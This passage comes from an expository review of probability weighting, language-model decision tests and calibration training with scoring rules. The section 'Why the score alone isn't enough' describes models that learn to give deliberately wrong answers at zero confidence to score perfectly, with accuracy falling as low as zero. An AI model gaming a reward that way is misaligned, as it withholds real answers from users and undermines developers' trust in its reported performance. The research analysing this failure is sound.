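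The sports result may reflect good coaching rather than a bias. A team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left will probably lose if it plays safe, so the two versions differ in more than their framing. The study also doesn't measure probability weighting, since the chances were the same in both versions.

The options in Payne's stories had equal expected values, which also helps explain why o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning switched on, showed framing effects there when the reasoning models tested by Ge and colleagues barely did. A model could choose between Ge and colleagues' paired lotteries by calculating which had the higher expected value, but the same calculation in Payne's stories gave a tie, leaving only the story to base a choice on.

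The same problem affects a result from Tak and colleagues. Their model almost always preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. But the two bets had matched expected values, so a model that merely broke ties in favour of the known odds would make the same choices as one that was extremely averse to ambiguity. When Baillon and colleagues tested people, they made the prize for the bet with unknown odds slightly larger. Doing the same here would show whether the model would accept a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

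### Problems the model may have seen before

Language models train on text that includes decision theory textbooks, so their answers to a famous problem may reflect recall rather than preference. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for instance, gave models a question that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

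Most models gave similarly modest answers. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite price, and the median was $10. When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21, 26 models bid about $21.

The original game pays at least as much as the capped version however the coin lands, yet at least ten models must have bid more for the capped version. No weighting function can explain this, since a rank-dependent agent never bids more for a gamble that pays no more in any outcome. More likely, the models repeated the familiar human answer to the famous version and calculated an answer to the unfamiliar one. Most of them had to answer with only a number and had their reasoning mode switched off, so they had little opportunity to detect the inconsistency.

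Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" lowered some bids but left most response patterns unchanged. Researchers who use models in place of human subjects should therefore check altered versions of a problem as well as the standard one.

### What would count as a payoff?

Economists make subjects' pay depend on their answers, so that the answers affect something the subjects want. Most tests of language models involve no payment, and it isn't obvious what paying a model would mean. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of a model asked whether it prefers $20 or $30. The reasoning goes back and forth before concluding that the right answer is "Indifferent", because the model can't receive money, but the final answer is B, the $30.

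An experimenter could instead promise an outcome that the model ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such promises motivate models. They first measured preferences with a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Each model chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, so that larger differences in utility implied more predictable choices. For the seven models tested, these utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had set aside.

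The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. For each task, a model wrote one version when the outcome at stake was one it had ranked high, and another when it was one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two versions without seeing these funding promises.

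| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
| --- | --- |
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort | 77% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 41% |

The models' own rankings of outcomes didn't affect how well they wrote. But they had room to improve, since they wrote better when told to, and they responded to consequences, since harmful ones made their work worse.

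However, effort is a demanding test of preferences. Choosing either of two lotteries takes the same work, so an outcome could affect a model's choice without leading it to write a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

An experimenter could give a model's choice real consequences by carrying it out, for example by donating to the charity the model picks or giving it the task it prefers. The model would also need some reason to expect this, because a promise in a prompt looks the same whether or not anyone keeps it. Rewards during training, by contrast, change how the model behaves afterwards whether or not it believes a promise.

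### When does a fitted function show a preference?

A weighting function can describe a model's answers accurately without showing that the model has preferences of its own. When Tak and colleagues told their model to act frightened, it never gambled in the tested range, and the fitted function gave little weight even to high chances of winning. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be cautious or aggressive and moved its average score on the risk questionnaire from 16 to 45. In both cases, the fitted curve or score describes the role the prompt assigned.

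A model can also be trained to keep a disposition without such instructions. Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0045, then estimated β at 0.00456 from its choices between new pairs of portfolios. But the training and the test used the same kind of portfolio question, so the result doesn't show that the model would be equally cautious when, say, advising a patient about surgery.

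Consistent rankings are some evidence that a model has preferences. All 12 of the original models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and less risk above one with a lower return and more risk, and they rarely ranked portfolios in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But a spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula would pass these tests too. The evidence would be more convincing if the rankings stayed the same when the wording and response format changed, and if the model gave something up to get the option it ranked higher. A fitted function may be all an analyst needs to predict which portfolio a model will recommend in the same format.

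### Testing the axioms in separate conversations

Economists have to assume that human subjects decide each question in isolation. With a language model, researchers can ask each question in a new conversation, as Buchanan and Foster did. The model then has no other questions to combine with the current one, so Holt's objection to random task payment doesn't apply.

A single prompt can still contain a compound lottery. If it describes the BDM mechanism, the price the model states may depend on whether it multiplies the probabilities across stages or treats each possible offer separately. As with people, an experimenter could check whether that price changes with the range of offers.

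Asking a model three questions, each in a new conversation, could show which axiom its answers violate. Using unfamiliar amounts in the questions makes the model less likely to recall a textbook example.

1. $2,900 for sure, or an 85% chance of $3,700.
2. A 20% chance of $2,900, or a 17% chance of $3,700.
3. With a 20% chance, the model will receive whichever option it picks now: $2,900 for sure, or an 85% chance of $3,700. Otherwise it gets nothing.

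An expected value maximiser picks the chance of $3,700 every time. The inverse-S agent takes the sure $2,900 in question 1, because the gamble is worth only about $2,420 to her. In question 2, she values the two options at about $760 and $890, so she switches to the larger prize. Her answer to question 3 depends on how she treats compound lotteries.

| Pattern of answers | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
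| Same prize in all three | No violation |
| 1 and 2 differ, and 3 matches 2 | Independence and compound independence fail |
| 1 and 2 differ, and 3 matches 1 | Independence and reduction fail |
| 1 and 2 match, and 3 differs | Reduction and compound independence both fail |

The prompt shouldn't tell the model what to want. Tak and colleagues' test of independence instructed models to maximise their monetary gain, so it partly measured how well they followed instructions. In their printed example, both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. The inverse-S agent would pass, because she never prefers an option that sometimes pays less and never pays more. Buchanan and Foster report many failures of a different property, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option is added.

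The method in *Utility Engineering* allows a further test if some of the outcomes are lotteries. An analyst can compare each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Suppose two prizes have utilities of 0 and 1, and an even chance of getting either has a fitted utility of 0.42, which is below the average of 0.5. The inverse-S agent would produce this result. But the method infers the utility scale from how predictable the choices are, so an expected utility maximiser might produce it too if its choices were noisier for some pairs than for others.

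To study random task payment itself, an experimenter would ask a model several questions in one conversation and tell it that a random draw will decide which one counts. As in Brown and Healy's design, the experimenter should compare these answers with answers from conversations that contain the same questions but in which the model is told in advance which one counts. Separate conversations for each question would be a worse comparison because they would also remove the other questions and the model's earlier answers.

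A language model that has learned to imitate many writers may behave like a mixed group of people, taking a cautious role in one conversation and a bold one in the next. Repeated answers to one prompt may therefore have the same problem as experiments on groups of people, where the majority can switch between two questions although nobody's preference does. Asking both questions in the same conversation would make it more likely that one role answers both, but the first answer could then influence the second.

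## Do scoring rules make trained models report honest confidence?

A developer can use a scoring rule to adjust a language model until its reports score well, whereas an experimenter can only pay a forecaster by the same rule and see how she responds. Standard training for reasoning gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and models trained this way tend to become overconfident. Several groups have therefore had models state a confidence with each answer and added a proper scoring rule to the reward.

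### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a quadratic penalty from the usual reward. A model that states confidence q earns

1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right, and

−q² if it is wrong.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. A model that maximises expected reward therefore gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. The reward is a rescaled form of the probability price list. With "my answer is right" as the event, it equals twice the respondent's chance of winning under the price list, minus 1.

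Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p has to mean how often the model is right in cases it can't tell apart. Honest confidence here means calibrated confidence, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Scoring rules are used with people to elicit beliefs they already hold, but training can produce calibrated reports whether or not the model had such a belief beforehand.

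### Why the score alone isn't enough

Unlike a weather forecaster, a model can influence the outcome it is scored on, because it also chooses the answer. If the reward is only a scoring rule, the model can earn a perfect score by giving a useless answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the quadratic score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoid this by generating the answer first and training only the confidence. They reward a stated confidence q with the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

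Adding 1 for a right answer doesn't repair the logarithmic score. An honest model then earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, which is less than the 0 it could get from a deliberately wrong answer. A real attempt pays only when p is above about 0.65. Doubling the quadratic penalty creates the same problem below p = 0.5.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed.

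| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With quadratic penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double quadratic penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, where the incentive to give up is strongest. But a bad incentive doesn't always produce bad behaviour. When Damani and colleagues trained a larger model with the logarithmic version on similar questions, its accuracy was 59.5%, only slightly below the 62.1% with the quadratic version.

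### How well does it work?

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the paragraph questions (HotpotQA) and another on mathematics, then tested both on other kinds of question as well.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error, other kinds |
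| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| HotpotQA, with quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Mathematics, right answers only | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| Mathematics, with quadratic penalty | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy on the training task and greatly improved calibration. On unfamiliar questions it halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of more than 20 points is still too large to rely on the stated confidence. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since prompting the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 37 points to 34.

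A model can be calibrated without being informative, for example by stating its average accuracy every time. A useful check is how often the model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the quadratic penalty raised this rate from 50%, no better than chance, to 69%.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Its calibration error fell from 34.6 points to 2.3, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5. On common-sense questions, the error was 28.2 points before training and 29.3 after, although the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

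In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to real events, such as policy decisions. Their model searched news articles and gave a probability to each possible outcome. It couldn't influence the events, so the quadratic score needed no bonus for being right. After training on 1,028 prediction-market questions, the model picked the correct outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and its average squared error fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability would have produced an error of 0.771. Most of the gain came from reporting better probabilities. Given the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower than the original's, while the better articles it found reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.02.

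### Selected by a reward, not choosing for it

None of these proofs depends on how the model would choose among lotteries. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard training objective as maximising expected reward, which favours outputs that score well on average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the usual algorithms make an output more likely if its expected reward is above average and less likely if it is below.

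Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on some kind of question, and sometimes states a confidence of 0.75 and sometimes 0.57. The average reward is 0.563 when it states 0.75 and 0.530 when it states 0.57, so training makes 0.75 more common. The inverse-S agent would choose 0.57 if someone offered her these rewards as money. A model might choose the same way in a test with lotteries, but it never faces that choice in training. Damani and colleagues prompt their model for a confidence without mentioning a reward, and Ye and colleagues keep the outcomes and rewards out of the text that their model sees.

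The snow example that Offerman and colleagues gave their subjects works better for trained models than it did for people, because training adds up the effects of thousands of scored answers.

A model's existing habits can still matter, because training can reinforce only reports that the model sometimes makes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step training run, with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues, in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly. A weak incentive to lower confidence may also help explain why it barely moved. For a model that is right 75% of the time, lowering its confidence from 0.92 to 0.90 raises the average reward by less than 0.01, whereas changing a wrong answer to a right one at a confidence of 0.92 raises the reward by 1.84.

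Training can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it, even while the quadratic score keeps improving. In an experiment reported in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked after about 400 steps. With one combination of model and dataset, the model stated only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

When training stops short of the optimum, the shape of the scoring rule matters. Under the quadratic rule, overstating or understating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected score by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tried a proper rule that gives a score of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. At a true chance of 0.75, overstating by 20 points lowers the expected score by 0.20, while understating by 20 points lowers it by 0.05. Models trained on rules that penalize overstatement more heavily generally ended up less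 confident. This second rule also lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, from 53% to 33% on the easy ones, although in theory it gives models no reason to answer wrongly.

### Objectives that are not averages

A developer who worries about disasters might train a model to improve its worst results instead of its average. Suppose training counts only the worse-scoring half of the model's attempts at each kind of question. If the model is right 75% of the time, that half contains all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Training then rewards the model as if it were right half the time, so the best confidence to report is 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, the best report is 0.8, and if it is right less than half the time, the best report is 0.

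More generally, suppose training maximises the average of u(reward), where u is concave, as it is for a risk-averse person. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, the best report satisfies

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × u′(H) / u′(L),

where H and L are the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence q. H is always larger than L, so u′(H) is smaller than u′(L) and the model understates its confidence at every level. With the quadratic score alone, the error would pull reports towards one half, as it does for a risk-averse forecaster.

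An objective that favours good luck leads a model to overstate its confidence. If training counts only the better of two independent attempts, a model that is right 75% of the time has a 94% chance of being right at least once. If it must state the same confidence both times, its best report is therefore 0.94 rather than 0.75.

### Normalisation and clipping

A training algorithm can also distort the reward without anyone intending it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only the division distorts the reward.

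Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's reports cluster around 0.7. Small differences between reports change the score less if the event happens than if it doesn't. For any smooth proper rule, the ratio is about 3 to 7. Dividing by the spread therefore gives extra influence to the cases in which the event happens. The report that training now favours is

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.84.

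Once the reports cluster around 0.84, the same calculation gives 0.93, and the target keeps moving towards certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec found this in a simulation, where GRPO drove reports to the highest or lowest available probability. The calibration error was 23.9 points with the division and 0.2 points without it. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 29.2 points with the division and 3.6 points without it, while accuracy was almost the same. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left the division out.

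The logarithmic score needs a limit on its penalty because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Ye and colleagues prove that the score stops being proper if the developer treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A model that is 99.95% sure then does better on average by claiming certainty, since the penalty for being wrong is the same. In fact, the model does best to claim certainty whenever it is more than about 99.7% sure. An exaggeration that small hardly matters, but with a limit of 0.05 the model would do best to claim certainty whenever it was more than 87% sure.

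Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead limit the stated confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, which only removes distinctions outside that range. Their scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has a larger effect, because the penalty for a wrong answer at 10 is so large that 9 is the better report unless the model is right at least about 98% of the time.

GRPO and similar algorithms also clip the size of each update to keep training stable. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping didn't bias the reported probabilities, even with a very low threshold.

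### When the model chooses

Risk attitudes matter again if a model treats a reward as an offer and decides how to respond. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz devised by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that maximises its expected score should answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

Suppose a prompt explains these rules to a model that treats points as the inverse-S agent treats money. The model would answer only when its decision weight for being right was above t. With t at 75%, it would abstain unless its chance of being right was at least 93%. With t at 10%, it would answer even if that chance was 3%. If the prompt instead offered the reward of Damani and colleagues, a right answer would always be the better outcome, so the model would report w(p), which is 0.57 when the true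 chance is 0.75 and 0.19 when it is 0.1.

A model could reason this way during training too, if it guessed how the developer was scoring it. But playing safe would lower its average reward, so further training would tend to remove the habit. When the offer is made in a prompt and no training follows, nothing corrects the habit. The probability price list would remove the effect of weighting, as it does for people, but it would still work only if the prize motivated the model. Promised outcomes didn't motivate the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested.

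## Should a learner correct for probability weighting or respect it?

A system that has measured a person's utilities and decision weights separately still has to choose how to act for her. It can drop the weights and maximise expected utility, or it can keep them and rank options as she does.

Suppose the inverse-S agent asks such a system to choose for her between $60 for sure and a 70% chance of $100. She gives the 70% chance a weight of 0.53, so the gamble is worth about $53 to her and she would take the $60. Her utility equals money, so a system that corrects for her weighting values the gamble at $70 and takes it. Correcting can also mean taking less risk. She would choose a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $15, while the system would take the $15.

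The expected utility maximiser with square-root utility and the pessimistic agent both prefer the $60. A system that corrects for probability weighting follows the maximiser's choice, because her caution comes from her utility function, but overrules the pessimistic agent, whose caution comes from probability weighting. The two agents rank all single-prize lotteries identically, so the system can't distinguish them without also observing their choices among lotteries with two positive prizes.

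### Savage changes his mind

The best-known argument for correcting comes from Leonard Savage's reaction to his own choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how Maurice Allais put two choice problems to him over lunch at a Paris conference in 1952. Savage's answers showed the common consequence effect, so they violated an axiom of his own theory.

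Savage later rewrote the four gambles in these problems as a lottery with 100 tickets. He had originally chosen gamble 1 over gamble 2, and gamble 4 over gamble 3:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice within each pair makes no difference. On the first 11 tickets, the two pairs are identical. Savage preferred the $500,000 on those tickets, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a car costing over $2,000 because the difference seems trifling, then realises that he wouldn't pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

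The argument works only if the payments on tickets 12 to 100 don't affect how good the first 11 are. Allais denied this, because he thought the chances in a gamble could complement one another. In gamble 1 the first 11 tickets complete a guarantee, which they can't do in gamble 3. Allais required only that a rational person rank options consistently, use known probabilities, and prefer better chances of more money, and the inverse-S agent does all three.

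Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage reasoned his way to consistent preferences but deny that this entitles anyone to correct other people. Savage came to approve of the ticket table as the right way to look at the original problems. He hadn't misread those problems, which stated every amount and probability plainly. Someone else might work through the same table and keep her first answer, or return to it when she next sees the original wording. A system can show a user the table, but it can't assume she will react as Savage did.

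### Can weighting cost her money?

Another argument for correcting is that people who violate independence can lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive. Suppose the inverse-S agent has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where she will receive $3,000. A trader offers to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000 if she pays $100 now. If she reduces the two stages to a single gamble, the trade gives her a 20% chance of $4,000, which is worth about $1,040 to her. That is about $170 more than her original 25% chance of $3,000 is worth to her, so she pays.

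If she reaches the second stage, she now values the 80% chance at $2,430. The trader offers to swap it back for the $3,000 for a $500 fee, and she accepts. She ends up with the $3,000 she would have had anyway, minus $600. If she never reaches the second stage, she has lost $100.

| What the trader relies on | Who avoids the loss |
| --- | --- |
| She judges the plan by its overall odds | Someone with compound independence, who values the staged gamble at about $706 and refuses the first trade |
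| She doesn't foresee the second trade | Someone who looks ahead and refuses the first trade |
| At the second stage, she ignores the risk she has already run | Someone who still counts that risk and refuses the second trade |

The first two escapes have drawbacks. The person with compound independence would pay over $300 to have the same 20% chance of $4,000 settled in one draw instead of two. The person who looks ahead gives up the plan she likes best because she expects to abandon it, and she would pay up to about $170 for a way to bind herself to it. A system acting for her could bind her by carrying out the original plan, but it would then have to refuse if she asked for the $3,000 at the second stage.

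The economist Peter Hammond generalised the argument in 1988. Someone must maximise expected utility if she carries out her plans, ignores everything that can no longer happen, and reduces compound lotteries.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects the requirement to ignore what can no longer happen. He argues that a risk a person has run without harm is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the coin lands, the choice ahead of her looks the same as before, but she doesn't toss again because both children have had their chance.

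An inverse-S agent who thinks this way still counts the 75% chance she had of getting nothing, so she keeps the 80% chance of $4,000 and refuses the second trade. But this makes her choices depend on her history. If a system starts working for her at the second stage, when the choice is between $3,000 and a gamble, the system can't infer her preference without knowing how she got there. It is also unclear how far back the system should look, since everyone has run some risks.

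### Measuring with one theory, advising with another

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to advise them. When it isn't possible to correct a person's biases in an interactive session, they recommend calculating the best decision from corrected utilities. In their experiment, questions about probabilities and questions about sure amounts gave conflicting utilities, and the correction removed the conflict.

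Someone who advises by expected utility has good reason to correct for probability weighting. The pessimistic agent values an even chance of $100 or $36 at $52. Expected utility values it at $68 with corrected utilities and at $64 with uncorrected utilities from the standard gamble. The $64 figure matches neither her own valuation nor the one the theory would recommend.

The experiment supports the measurements more than it supports the advice. In rank-dependent theory, a person's utilities predict her choices only in combination with her probability weights. An adviser who averages those utilities using unweighted probabilities must assume that they also measure how much each outcome matters to her. That assumption may be reasonable, but the standard argument for maximising expected utility doesn't establish it, because that argument derives utilities from choices that satisfy independence.

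### Weights as an attitude to risk

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, which has the same formula as rank-dependent utility, as an account of what rationality permits. In this theory, someone who gives a 70% chance a weight of 0.53 still knows that the chance is 70%. Her weights express how much she cares about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones. Two people can value money identically and agree about the odds, while one cares more about securing a decent minimum. Buchak argues that both may be choosing sensible means to their ends, because their ends don't settle how to trade a safer minimum against a higher average.

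A defender of expected utility can reply that a person's dread of a bad result, or regret over it, is part of the outcome and belongs in its utility. The defender can also reply that a safe minimum matters less over many choices. If the inverse-S agent faces the choice between $60 and a 70% chance of $100 ten times, with independent draws, she values the ten gambles together at about $651 and the ten sure payments at $600. A system that makes this choice for her every week therefore has to decide whether to respect her preference in each single choice or her preference over the whole series.

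Buchak's defence also covers only weights that reflect a real attitude to risk. If the inverse-S agent overvalues a 10% chance because she finds it hard to work out what it is worth, a system that copies her weights repeats her mistake. Buchak has argued in later work that when we choose for someone else, we should follow that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

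### What people do when they see the conflict

Researchers have also asked people whether they regard their own violations as mistakes. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave Allais's problems to 29 people, and 59% made choices that violate independence. They then showed these people Savage's argument for independence and the others an argument for Allais's position. Most people in both groups stood by their choices.

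A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Each person again read only the argument against her own choices. Of the 60 who had violated independence, 32 satisfied it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had satisfied it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's argument. The violation rate therefore stayed at about 41%. The violations had been split fairly evenly between the two possible directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 were in the direction Allais defended.

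Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the principles before showing them any conflict. They described six axioms as rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries, and asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. For independence, 83% said yes, while only 14% accepted a nonsense rule that always made the opposite choice. Yet three quarters of those who accepted the independence rule then violated it when choosing between lotteries themselves.

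The researchers then showed people each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, or leave everything as it was. They also ran an online version focused on independence with 500 people.

| Rule in conflict with choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
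| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes, but the evidence is weak for independence. Online, people were just as willing to change their choices to fit a nonsense rule as to fit independence. Only the less reflective people tended to side with the axiom. Those with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their choices 36% of the time and dropped the independence rule 17% of the time, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

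Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. The tendency to change choices to fit a sensible rule more often than a nonsense one came from only two axioms, transitivity and the requirement that someone who picks an option from a set of three also picks it when one of the others is removed. They found no evidence that people saw their violations of independence as mistakes, though they suggest people may have trouble recognising violations that involve mixtures of lotteries.

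Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the nonsense rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They also let people review all their choices, including those that fitted the axioms. They tested only the part of independence that Allais's example violates, along with three other axioms. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They chose lotteries that might give people a reason to violate the axioms, such as avoiding regret, so the 70% may not apply to more ordinary choices.

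### What to ask the user

A developer who wants to correct for probability weighting needs to measure utility accurately, because any weighting mistaken for utility will affect the system's advice. A developer who wants to respect the weighting must also measure the weights on the kind of decision the system will make. This requires knowing whether the user is thinking about a single choice or a long series and, if Machina is right, what risks the user has already run.

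Whether a learner corrects for probability weighting or respects it, it can learn from asking people to review their inconsistent answers. But showing them only Savage's ticket table will probably turn some towards expected utility, and showing them only Allais's argument will probably turn others away from it. The learner should present both arguments, let people leave the conflict unresolved, and keep the original answers as well as the revised ones. Repeating the original question later would show whether a revision lasts.

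Long reviews may do little but tire people. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

The system can ask fewer questions because correcting for probability weighting and respecting it often lead to the same choice. For a 70% chance of $100, it needs to ask the inverse-S agent only about sure amounts between $53 and $70. If it can't ask, the reviews give it little reason to overrule her. Even people who had wanted their choices made according to the independence axiom changed them to fit it in only about a third of violations.
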